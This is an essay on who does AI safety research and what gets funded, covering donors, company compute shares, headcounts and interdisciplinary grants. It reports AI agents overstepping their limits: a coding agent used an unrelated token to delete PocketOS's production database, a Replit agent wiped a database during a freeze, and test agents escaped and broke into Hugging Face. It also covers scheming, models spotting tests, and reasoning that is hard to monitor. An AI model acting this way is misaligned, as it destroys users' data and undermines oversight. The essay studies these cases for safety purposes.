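# Who should do AI safety research, and what should be funded first

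## What AI safety research is and who decides what gets studied

AI safety research is meant to reduce serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some of it is technical, such as work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Other work concerns AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, agreements and company rules that shape how people build and use AI, as well as the study of those rules. Capability research, by contrast, makes AI systems more powerful, though the line between the two is not sharp. In 2017 safety researchers showed how to train a system on human judgements of its behaviour. This method is now considered ordinary machine learning and is a standard step in turning a raw language model into a commercial product.

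Most of the worry is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write code, summarise a contract and operate a computer, whereas a narrow system such as a chess program does one job. Because the most capable models change every few months, legislators need a more stable definition. The Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California’s SB 53* that the state defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and a "large" frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million.

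*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) groups the harms under three headings. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, under a mandate from the governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023. Malicious use covers fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions are failures to operate as the developer or user intended, such as inventing facts or writing broken code. Systemic risks come from widespread use and include lost jobs and a weakening of people's own judgement. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report places it under malfunctions, but it is better treated separately.

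The evidence for these harms is very uneven. The victims of fraud and cyberattacks can be counted. For loss of control, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on laboratory studies, modelling and theory, and experts disagree about whether it is plausible at all. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that the systems of the time could not cause it. Some of this has since changed. In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reported that behaviour which undermines human control had become a major practical obstacle to safety testing, for instance because some models can detect that they are being tested. It also noted that several developers could no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse.

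Their document shows why the definition of the field matters. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed on four areas of work: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from failures that the other work doesn't prevent. The document covers only technical research and explicitly excludes policy research. Yet the same summary acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt them. If so, someone has to study those incentives, and it is not obvious that computer scientists should do it.

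### One deleted database, five questions

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a US company whose software rental firms use to handle reservations, payments and vehicles. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands on a computer, with little supervision. This agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder, Jer Crane, quoted in Raj's *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*, the agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send the command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Crane had created that token only for managing web domains.

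The command worked because the token gave access to the whole account, far more than its purpose required, according to Railway's account of the incident (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately. It also made the backups look unavailable. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor. Railway eventually recovered the data.

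A computer scientist would ask why the model acted on an assumption it had not checked. When asked afterwards, the agent produced a long explanation saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test copy. But that explanation is another output of the model, not a log of what caused the deletion. To find the cause, the researcher would set up the same situation many times, change one thing at a time (such as the wording of the task or whether the agent can access a token), and count the deletions. The researcher would also test whether different training lowers the count, or whether a second system could catch the command before it runs. Written instructions are evidently not enough to prevent such deletions. Crane had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, as Futurism reported, and in July 2025 an agent from the company Replit wiped a live database during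 a declared freeze on all changes, according to Fortune (2025). Two incidents are too few to establish a failure rate.

An economist would ask who gains from speed and who bears the loss from the accident. A coding agent that stops to ask permission is slower, and probably harder to sell. PocketOS benefited from a fast one. The rental firms had no part in that choice, and by Crane's account some of them cannot run their businesses without his software. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and they usually predict that people take too little care when others bear part of the loss. An economist could then study what insurance, price or penalty would get a firm to use a token with narrower permissions.

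The chain includes at least four companies: the developer of the model, the maker of the coding tool, the cloud provider and PocketOS itself. Contracts may partly settle which of them, if any, owes the rental firms anything. Beyond that, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists liability for harm by AI agents as an unsolved problem for policymakers, and a harder one when several agents interact and nobody can tell which one failed.

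A psychologist would study the people involved. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny, and a psychologist could test whether a top-rated model with a page of safety rules might make users check less than they would with a worse tool. The effect of headlines on blame could also be tested. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, for example, treats generated text as an admission of guilt, and readers who take it that way may stop asking about the token.

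Safety engineers assume that some component will fail, and ask why a single failure was able to reach the data. Railway took this approach when it added a 48-hour delay to deletions through its programming interface and to deletions of backups, which it could do without understanding the model any better.

The engineer's fix was quick and cheap, and it works whatever the reason for the agent's mistake. But this approach looks better here than it would in other cases, because somebody could restore the data. Nobody can recall a released pathogen, or a model whose parameters anyone can already download. Barriers also depend on the agent not getting around them. Abdelwahab admits that Railway already had most of the right protections in the dashboard, but the agent took an older route that lacked them. With a more capable system, it is much harder to avoid the computer scientist's question about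 what the model tends to do. Which discipline looks most useful depends a good deal on which harm we are trying to prevent.

### From philosophy to experiments

Few of these professions were involved at the start. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that machines far more capable than humans could be catastrophic for humanity. Research on AI ethics, which deals with bias and other present harms, developed separately and has largely stayed separate. Early safety research took place at small independent institutes, when there was hardly any money and almost no industry. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005, and the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned to AI risk the same year, later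 concentrating on the mathematics of idealised agents.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, held a conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter on AI research. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy then became the field's first large donor. A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* recast the philosophers' worries as five problems that machine-learning researchers could work on. One was negative side effects, the damage a system does while pursuing its goal, as happened at PocketOS. Another was reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing the task. The other three were how to supervise work that people cannot easily check, how a system can try new actions safely, and how it can cope with conditions unlike those in its training.

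By about 2020 it had become clear that powerful AI would probably come from large neural networks, and researchers turned to studying real models. Some tried to understand how the models work internally (interpretability), some tested them for dangerous abilities, and others began designing safeguards meant to work even if a model were misaligned. The older work declined, and in 2024 the Future of Humanity Institute closed and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute switched from technical research to communications and policy.

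Governments became heavily involved in AI safety in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject. Britain hosted the Bletchley summit that November, and both Britain and the United States set up institutes to evaluate advanced models. In 2025 both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names, which became the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States.

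A table of 323 dated events in AI safety, running from 2005 to June 2026, gives a rough idea of how much the field's focus has shifted. Foundations and strategy, which here means philosophy, the mathematics of agents and forecasting, fell from 67% of the recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. Researchers accounted for 56% of the early events and 29% of the late ones, by which time government and industry accounted for about a quarter each.

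The table's compiler warns that it counts the events that were collected, not everything that happened. The early period has only nine events, so 67% means six of them. The research milestones for 2024 and 2025 came from a review of *technical* safety work, which alone would tilt the later mix toward technical work. The direction of the shift is believable because the openings and closures above point the same way, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

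### Who decides

Four kinds of decision-makers now determine what gets studied, and companies have the most influence because they own the models. They choose which outsiders may examine a model, how much computing power their own safety staff get, and which results they publish. These choices can change quickly. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling systems smarter than people and promised it 20% of its computing power over four years. By May 2024, the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had disbanded it.

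Governments can require AI developers to report information that researchers could not get by asking. California's law, for example, makes frontier developers write down how they manage risks and report safety incidents. Governments can also use their own budgets to hire staff to test models directly.

Philanthropic funders influence what gets studied by making grants, which are especially useful for backing a question before any university department or company wants to study it. But grant funding can disappear, as it did when the FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. The fund had given money to AI safety for about half a year, and some recipients had to give money back.

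Researchers choose their own problems, within limits, and occasionally define problems for everyone else, as *Concrete Problems* did. But they are not independent, because an experiment on a frontier model requires access, which a company grants, and money, which usually comes from one of the other three groups. The groups also overlap. Contributors to Casper and Mindermann's agenda included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, officials from several governments, academics, and Jaan Tallinn, who funds safety work.

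People disagree about what AI safety grants should fund next, and most hold one of four views. Many machine-learning researchers would put technical work first, since no law can make a company use a safety method that does not exist. Others answer that companies fail to use methods that already work, so more of the money should go to economists, lawyers and political scientists to study incentives and rules. A third group focuses on the people and organisations around an AI system, and would fund social science, ethics and safety engineering. A fourth group thinks the money would do more good outside safety research.

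Much of the disagreement is about facts that are hard to establish. It is unclear how to tell a neglected question from a hopeless one, and whether funding can produce good researchers before the systems they are meant to study exist. It is also unclear whether projects that combine disciplines achieve more than separate projects in each discipline, and how far lessons from earlier dangers, such as acid rain and nuclear weapons, apply to AI.

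## How much money and how many people there are, and where they go

Philanthropists are giving much more to AI safety in 2026 than they did in 2025, and most of the big donors have been in the field for years. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Roughly 70 of its 180 staff work on AI safety, one of about a dozen causes it supports. Coefficient is more than doubling its giving to the field in 2026, but outsiders can't calculate the exact total because some of its grants are not public.

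Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. By its own count, it had moved $266 million towards reducing AI risk by June 2026. About $177 million of that had moved since the end of 2025, compared with a little over $60 million in all of 2025. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit interested in the misuse of AI and in cooperation between advanced AI systems, plans to more than triple its giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, expects to give about as much as usual. Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation, started a $10 million safety programme in 2025 but spends more of its AI money on beneficial uses and on making AI more capable.

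The one large newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI and owns a stake in it. Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, put that stake at more than $100 billion. It may be worth much more now, since OpenAI valued itself at $852 billion in March 2026 (Ruwitch, 2026). The foundation plans to give away $1 billion this year, which is less than 1% of the stake. Safety research may receive only a small part of that, because the safety of AI models is one of four subjects within one of the foundation's four programmes.

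| Funder | Latest figure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | about $1 billion in 2025 | all causes |
| Longview Philanthropy | $177 million, January to June 2026 | AI risk, including grants that it recommended and others paid for |
| Macroscopic | up to $100 million in 2026 | a plan; the nonprofit also funds animal welfare |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million in 2026 | a plan; mostly extreme risks from AI |
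| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million in 2025 | one safety programme; no published total for 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130 million by mid-2026, $1 billion planned for the year | all causes |

Government funding is harder to compare with these donors' grants because much of it pays for running an institute and testing models. The table of 323 events in the field's history includes about $340 million from governments, most of it since 2023. Britain accounts for some $159 million through its AI Security Institute (including the institute's Alignment Project, which pays for outside research) and another $74 million through the research agency ARIA. Canada follows with $36.5 million, the US National Science Foundation with $20 million and Australia with $19.7 million. The table's compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That may have been true for a year or two,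 but Longview alone has since moved more than half as much in six months as the table records for all governments.

### What companies spend

AI companies may well spend more on safety than all of these donors, but they publish very little about it. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, it did not disclose its spending on safety research in its draft prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which summarises Reuters' reading of the draft. Anthropic did tell investors that the returns on this spending are unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled people.

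Anthropic has disclosed more about computing power. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how AI companies allocate theirs. During one sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI systems did themselves, the share was 12%, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work. It also concedes that computing power is an imperfect measure, since some safety research needs people more than chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

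Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the prospectus that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Applying the 6% to that amount gives a very rough figure of $360 million, excluding salaries. A single company may therefore have spent twice as much on computing for safety as Longview moved in the same six months. A full year at that rate would nearly equal the $764 million in individual grants that the table of events lists for the whole field since 2005.

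This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. One week may not be typical, and the $5.93 billion includes ordinary use of Claude by Anthropic's staff, which the 6% may not cover. Still, company spending would be a minor item only if the estimate were far too high. Anthropic spends the money on the research it wants, and an outside group with a different idea cannot apply for it.

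### Why the totals disagree

Anyone who adds up funders' announcements will count some dollars twice. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research. They include Coefficient Giving and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. But Coefficient, under its old name, gave CSET $55 million in 2019. If CSET passed any of that money on to FAR.AI, it would be counted both as Coefficient's grant and as CSET's. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that plans to give about $20 million in its first round, raises the same problem because it draws on money from Tallinn and Moskovitz.

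FAR.AI's $30 million also consists of commitments, which a funder may pay over several years or not at all. The FTX Future Fund had the largest known gap between money promised and money paid. It announced about $160 million when it opened, but before it collapsed it had paid $18.7 million to identifiable AI safety recipients, or perhaps $32 million in all.

Even a single donor can have two defensible totals. Open Philanthropy's individual grants in the table of events add up to $177 million, while its published annual totals add up to about $304 million. The compiler is right not to combine them. He also counts separately about $268 million that investors put into start-ups working on AI safety and security, because investors expect their money back.

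How AI safety is defined can matter more than any of this. In October 2025 the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Omidyar Network and others launched Humanity AI, which will spend $500 million over five years. Its priorities are democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025). Humanity AI adds $100 million a year to the field's budget if AI safety includes harm to workers and elections, but almost nothing if it covers only catastrophes.

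### People and papers

Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the most careful public headcount, estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. Its estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. For comparison, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi.

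McAleese included the organisations he could find that focus on the safety of very advanced AI or contribute significantly to it. A reader replied that dozens were missing, and McAleese answered that he had never come across the ones the reader listed. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which also counts researchers at universities and large AI companies, estimates "several thousand people", according to EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*.

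The growth rate is uncertain for the same reason. McAleese's two totals, 400 and 1,100, imply growth of about 40% a year, whereas EA Crux Project gives 25%. Some of the apparent growth probably comes from better searching. The non-technical figure, which rose fivefold in three years, warrants the most caution.

Counts of papers differ even more. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), found about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023. The annual number grew by 312% over that period, but safety still made up only about 2% of all AI research. ETO uses a language model to classify the articles, which it warns produces some false positives, and it leaves out papers published only in Chinese. ETO's newer *AI safety* covers 2019 to 2024 and counts 11,829 articles with authors in the United States and 6,772 with authors in China. Over those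 years, China's output grew by 365% and that of the United States by 66%.

A narrower count covers only the three main machine-learning conferences, which accepted 9 safety papers in 2019 (0.3% of all accepted papers) and 370 in 2024 (4.2%). According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the share had risen more than 25-fold from its 2019 level by 2026, to above 8%.

The 2% and 8% figures don't form a trend because they cover different sets of papers. The 2% is a share of all AI research, including a great deal of applied work in medicine or engineering by researchers with no particular reason to think about safety. The 8% is a share of papers at the most selective venues, where popular new topics appear early. For 2023, the conference count gives 101 papers and a keyword search of preprints gives 890, while ETO's total averages 7,500 a year. All three counts show rapid growth,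 but a funder can't use them to determine how many researchers are working on a particular problem.

### Where the grants go, and what they miss

The table of events also sorts grants by topic. The largest category, with $326 million or over two-fifths of the total, is field-building, which means spending on training, jobs, meetings and institutions so that more people can work on a problem. This overstates field-building's share, because the compiler included the early budget of Britain's institute, and much of that institute's work is testing models. Evaluations, or tests of what models can do and how they behave, received about $97 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025 and most of it from governments. Grants for governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023.

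The compiler then compares grants with publications. He could assign only $1.04 million in grants to interpretability, but the number of preprints on the subject rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, and it is the largest safety topic at the three conferences. He calculates that interpretability has about 37 times as many papers as it would have at the field's average number of papers per grant dollar.

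The calculation includes only grants, so a donor cannot conclude from it that interpretability is badly short of money. Anthropic and Google DeepMind produced several of the best-known results in interpretability and paid for the salaries and computing power themselves, and the table includes none of that money. The calculation also leaves out $84 million in grants that the compiler could not assign to a single topic.

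Investment in start-ups is also missing. At the average rate of grant money per paper, interpretability's papers would correspond to about $38 million in grants. One interpretability company, Goodfire, raised $50 million from investors. Adding that would bring the topic roughly to the average, even if the average is recalculated to include all the start-up money in the table. So the factor of 37 mostly reflects who pays for interpretability.

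For governance, the comparison is misleading in the opposite direction. Governance grants outpaced preprints, but people who work on governance often write briefings, draft laws and comment on regulations, which never appear as preprints. A low number of papers per dollar is therefore weak evidence about whether the money did any good.

### The money behind Anthropic's listing

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company was worth a record $1.5 trillion at its debut, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reported that within days the shares had fallen below their initial sale price of $83, so the amounts below will all change.

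Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings, which come to about 1.7 billion shares. At $83 each, 80% is worth $113 billion, close to the $112 billion in the Associated Press story. The pledges are non-binding, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The founders could give this much without losing control of the company, because a founder can part with up to 98% of the stock held at the listing and keep a say in the special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

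About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a matching programme. The company donates three shares for each one donated by a longer-serving employee, and one for each donated by a newer employee. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, puts the employees' pledges at about $23 billion and the company's match at about $53 billion. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares for the match, which makes it firmer than the founders' pledges, though the company donates only if the employees do.

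The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund has already received nearly 847 million shares, just under 5% of the company. At $83 each, they are worth about $70 billion. The board can choose to add up to another 2% of the company each time the share price rises by half. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. It can otherwise use them as it likes, because the fund is a company it wholly owns. When Anthropic announced the fund in October, it had not yet said who would choose the recipients or when they would get the money.

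The first commitment from Anthropic's public benefit fund is $200 million to study how AI affects workers, and safety research is not the fund's main purpose. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* explains that Anthropic keeps its own safety research inside the business because that research also has commercial value.

Charities will have to wait for most of this money. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. After that, some will use donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors give now and recommend recipients later, so a charity may receive the money long after the donor gives it.

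It is also unclear how much will go to AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that a good part will go to safety research and to groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where each dollar does the most good. But the movement also supports global health and animal welfare, and charities in both areas are preparing for donations. At $95 a share, the fund, the employees' pledges and the match could together be worth about $156 billion, not counting the founders. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would be about twice as much as all the individual grants in the table of events combined. The field might not be able to use that much money well.

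### The worry about a few donors

Some people in the field fear that a handful of donors, several with ties to AI companies, will decide what counts as safety research. Moskovitz and Tuna, for example, were early investors in Anthropic, though they moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

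Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes a more specific conflict of interest. Anthropic's safety policy recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A nonprofit that owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still have good reason to avoid upsetting its donors.

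This can distort research even if everyone acts in good faith. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. Employees who sincerely agree will fund such work, and groups that want to halt AI development will probably get little. Holly Elmore, who runs one such group, PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. (Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its own main funder.) The refusal alone does not prove her point, because a funder might also turn down a campaign it expects to fail.

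Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replies that there is plenty of room for other organisations and that he does not expect Coefficient to be overwhelmingly dominant. Coefficient has reorganised into 13 funds that other donors can join. Donors also disagree with one another more than the critics suggest. Tallinn's priorities, for example, include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, none of which obviously benefits the industry. If half of Anthropic's staff donate, more than 2,000 additional donors will each be able to choose what to fund.

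This reply is only partly convincing. A research group with many funders can survive if one of them loses interest, as FAR.AI says of its own funding. But 2,000 donors who work for the same company, know the same people and consult the same few advisers may well choose similar projects. They would also all become poorer if Anthropic's share price fell, and the groups that depend on them would lose several funders at once. Governments and older foundations such as Ford and MacArthur are a better safeguard against both problems, because neither their views nor their budgets depend so heavily on one AI company.

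## The case for technical research first

The argument for funding technical research first is that laws, contracts and insurance premiums can push a company to use a safety method only if somebody has invented one. For the most serious harms, such as loss of control, no known method works reliably. The missing methods are technical, since they would have to change what a model learns, show what it is doing or stop it from acting. Additional funding should therefore go to people who can invent them.

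The claim about laws goes slightly too far, because a government can forbid companies to train or release a model until a reliable safety method exists. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law along these lines. Regulators could block a release, or even training inside the company, if they judged the risk unacceptable. But measuring that risk is also a technical problem, and without good tests regulators could only block everything or trust the company.

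There is good evidence that important methods are missing. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, admitted afterwards that there are no good approaches for overseeing many agents working together. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents, which often left out key details or were wrong and overconfident.

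This argument is harder to extend to funding. A donor's next grant may not help solve an important technical problem if companies are already paying for the work. Mathur reports that in December 2026 Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, on top of the dozens it had already moved. A donor who accepts the argument still has to find technical work that companies neglect or shouldn't be trusted to do alone.

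### What computer science contributes

Computer scientists test models, train them differently, look inside them and secure the systems around them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares models' behaviour in tests with their behaviour in real use, because some models can tell the difference. Models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although one would expect a model to behave better when it knows that someone is checking. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. The test was therefore useful for judging which model is safer, but not for estimating how often any of them will misbehave.

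Changes in training can greatly reduce how often models act deceptively in tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, tried to reduce scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while it pursues some other aim. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that they trained two models to read a set of rules against scheming and reason about them before acting. They measured the rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. That rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Some rare but serious failures remained. Part of the improvement may also be an illusion, since a model that has become better at spotting tests could be behaving well only during them.

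Interpretability might reveal whether that is happening. A model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers, which nobody can read directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of a model as a pair. One copy turns the list into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the model's state. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model internally registered that it was being tested, though its output did not mention it. Because the training does not reward the descriptions for being true, a plausible one can be wrong, so the researchers checked their main cases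 with other methods.

Security research protects models from theft and keeps human and AI intruders out of the systems around them. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to Mathur, and Amodei considers that number typical of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry. Anthropic has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The count of fixed flaws doesn't show how many remain, but each fix works regardless of what a model is trying to do, as does Railway's delay on deletions.

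OpenAI and Anthropic produced all four of these results, in one case with outside help. They have the models, computing power and staff, so people who agree that technical research should come first disagree about whether outside money should fund more work of this kind or something quite different.

### Frontier models or new disciplines

One camp wants to work on the newest models, mostly inside the companies that own them. Problems tend to appear in those models first, and researchers can test a fix at once. The recent history of interpretability shows how far this preference has spread. In 2023 researchers learned to identify combinations of artificial neurons that seemed to represent single concepts, and some hoped to map whole models this way. That hope had faded by 2024 and 2025, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts.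 Different teams got different maps of the same model, and tools built on the maps, such as lie detectors, generally did no better than simpler methods.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had long aimed to understand a model's mechanisms completely. It now wants to detect misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words and find the causes of unwanted behaviour, though it will keep doing some basic science.

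Part of the reason is that a model's written reasoning, which safety staff read to see what it is doing, may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar shift a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

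Two of the best-equipped teams in the world have turned away from a long-term project. A donor could see that as a reason to fund the work, since companies may now neglect it, or as a sign that it is too hard, in which case a smaller group with less access would probably do worse. The disappointments of 2024 and 2025 suggest that complete maps are too hard for now, but they are weaker evidence against other slow research.

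The other camp wants mathematicians, economists, physicists and cognitive scientists to work on the same problem. Experiments show how today's models behave, while a proof could hold for any model that meets its assumptions. *Computational Complexity Theory*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that high assurance will take formal guarantees as well as observation. Many safety proposals, for example, have a person or a weak AI system supervise a stronger one. Complexity theory studies how much computation a problem requires, and checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it. A complexity theorist can try to prove on which tasks a weak supervisor could catch a stronger system cheating, and on which it never could.

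A proof applies only to a mathematical description of the world. The research agency ARIA has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme, whose theory teams come largely from mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the teams are designing languages for describing part of the world and specifying safe behaviour in it. A computer could then check a proof that an AI controller behaves safely within that description. But if the description leaves something out, such as the older route by which the PocketOS agent deleted a volume, the proof offers no protection. The field's early work on idealised agents had a similar weakness.

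### The Alignment Project

The largest British effort to recruit these disciplines is the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in July 2025 with £15 million. The institute organised the agenda by discipline, so that newcomers could go straight to the questions that suit them, as UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* explains. CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research institute that helps to fund the project, lists eleven areas:

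- information theory and cryptography
- complexity theory
- economic theory and game theory
- probabilistic methods
- learning theory
- evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning (training by reward)
- cognitive science
- interpretability
- the design and evaluation of benchmarks
- methods for post-training and for eliciting what a model can do
- experiments on monitoring and red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses

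The Alignment Project deliberately chose areas that it thinks AI safety researchers underrate. For instance, it asks learning theorists why a model can score well in training and then act unsafely in a different setting (UK AISI, *Learning Theory*). It asks economists to find incentives that lead strategic AI agents to settle on behaviour people want (UK AISI, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*).

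Researchers had only six weeks to apply, but the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The funded projects come from 8 countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By the time the institute announced them in February 2026, new partners had brought the budget to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, or an average of about £450,000 per project. The whole programme cost roughly a tenth of what Anthropic spent on computing for safety in half a year, based on the very rough estimate above.

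The number of applications suggests that many researchers outside the field would work on alignment if someone paid them. But a first application takes little effort, so the number is weak evidence of how good they would be. The 41 shortlisted projects that went unfunded are a better guide. If all of them had deserved an average grant, funding them would have cost about £18 million more. That is a real opportunity for a donor, but it is far less than Anthropic's shareholders may soon give away.

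One funded project belongs to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues. They work on mechanism design, which looks for rules that lead self-interested parties to a desired outcome, and on information design, which concerns what each party gets to know. They plan to model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what trade-offs this creates. They will also study what they call memory design. A developer can decide what an AI system remembers, which an employer can't do with a human employee. For example, a system that keeps no memory of earlier tests might find it harder to tell a test from a real task. The team hopes to use these models to derive rules for deployed AI systems that balance capability against safety.

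Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are starting from physics. An optimiser is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Many settings of the parameters can fit the training data, and it is hard to predict which one today's optimisers will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, whose results are designed to follow a known probability distribution. The Stanford team will first test it at a meaningful scale, including whether changing one component of the model speeds up training. It will then examine whether the optimiser's predictability gives any control over training, in the hope of steering it towards complex solutions that are aligned and away from simpler ones that are not. Even if that fails, the optimiser may still train models faster, which would help capability research too.

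Both projects are long shots, and an AI company with a release due in a few weeks is unlikely to start either. It is unknown whether they will ever affect a frontier model. Knowing the distribution over trained models, for instance, would be of little use if nobody could tell which of those models were aligned.

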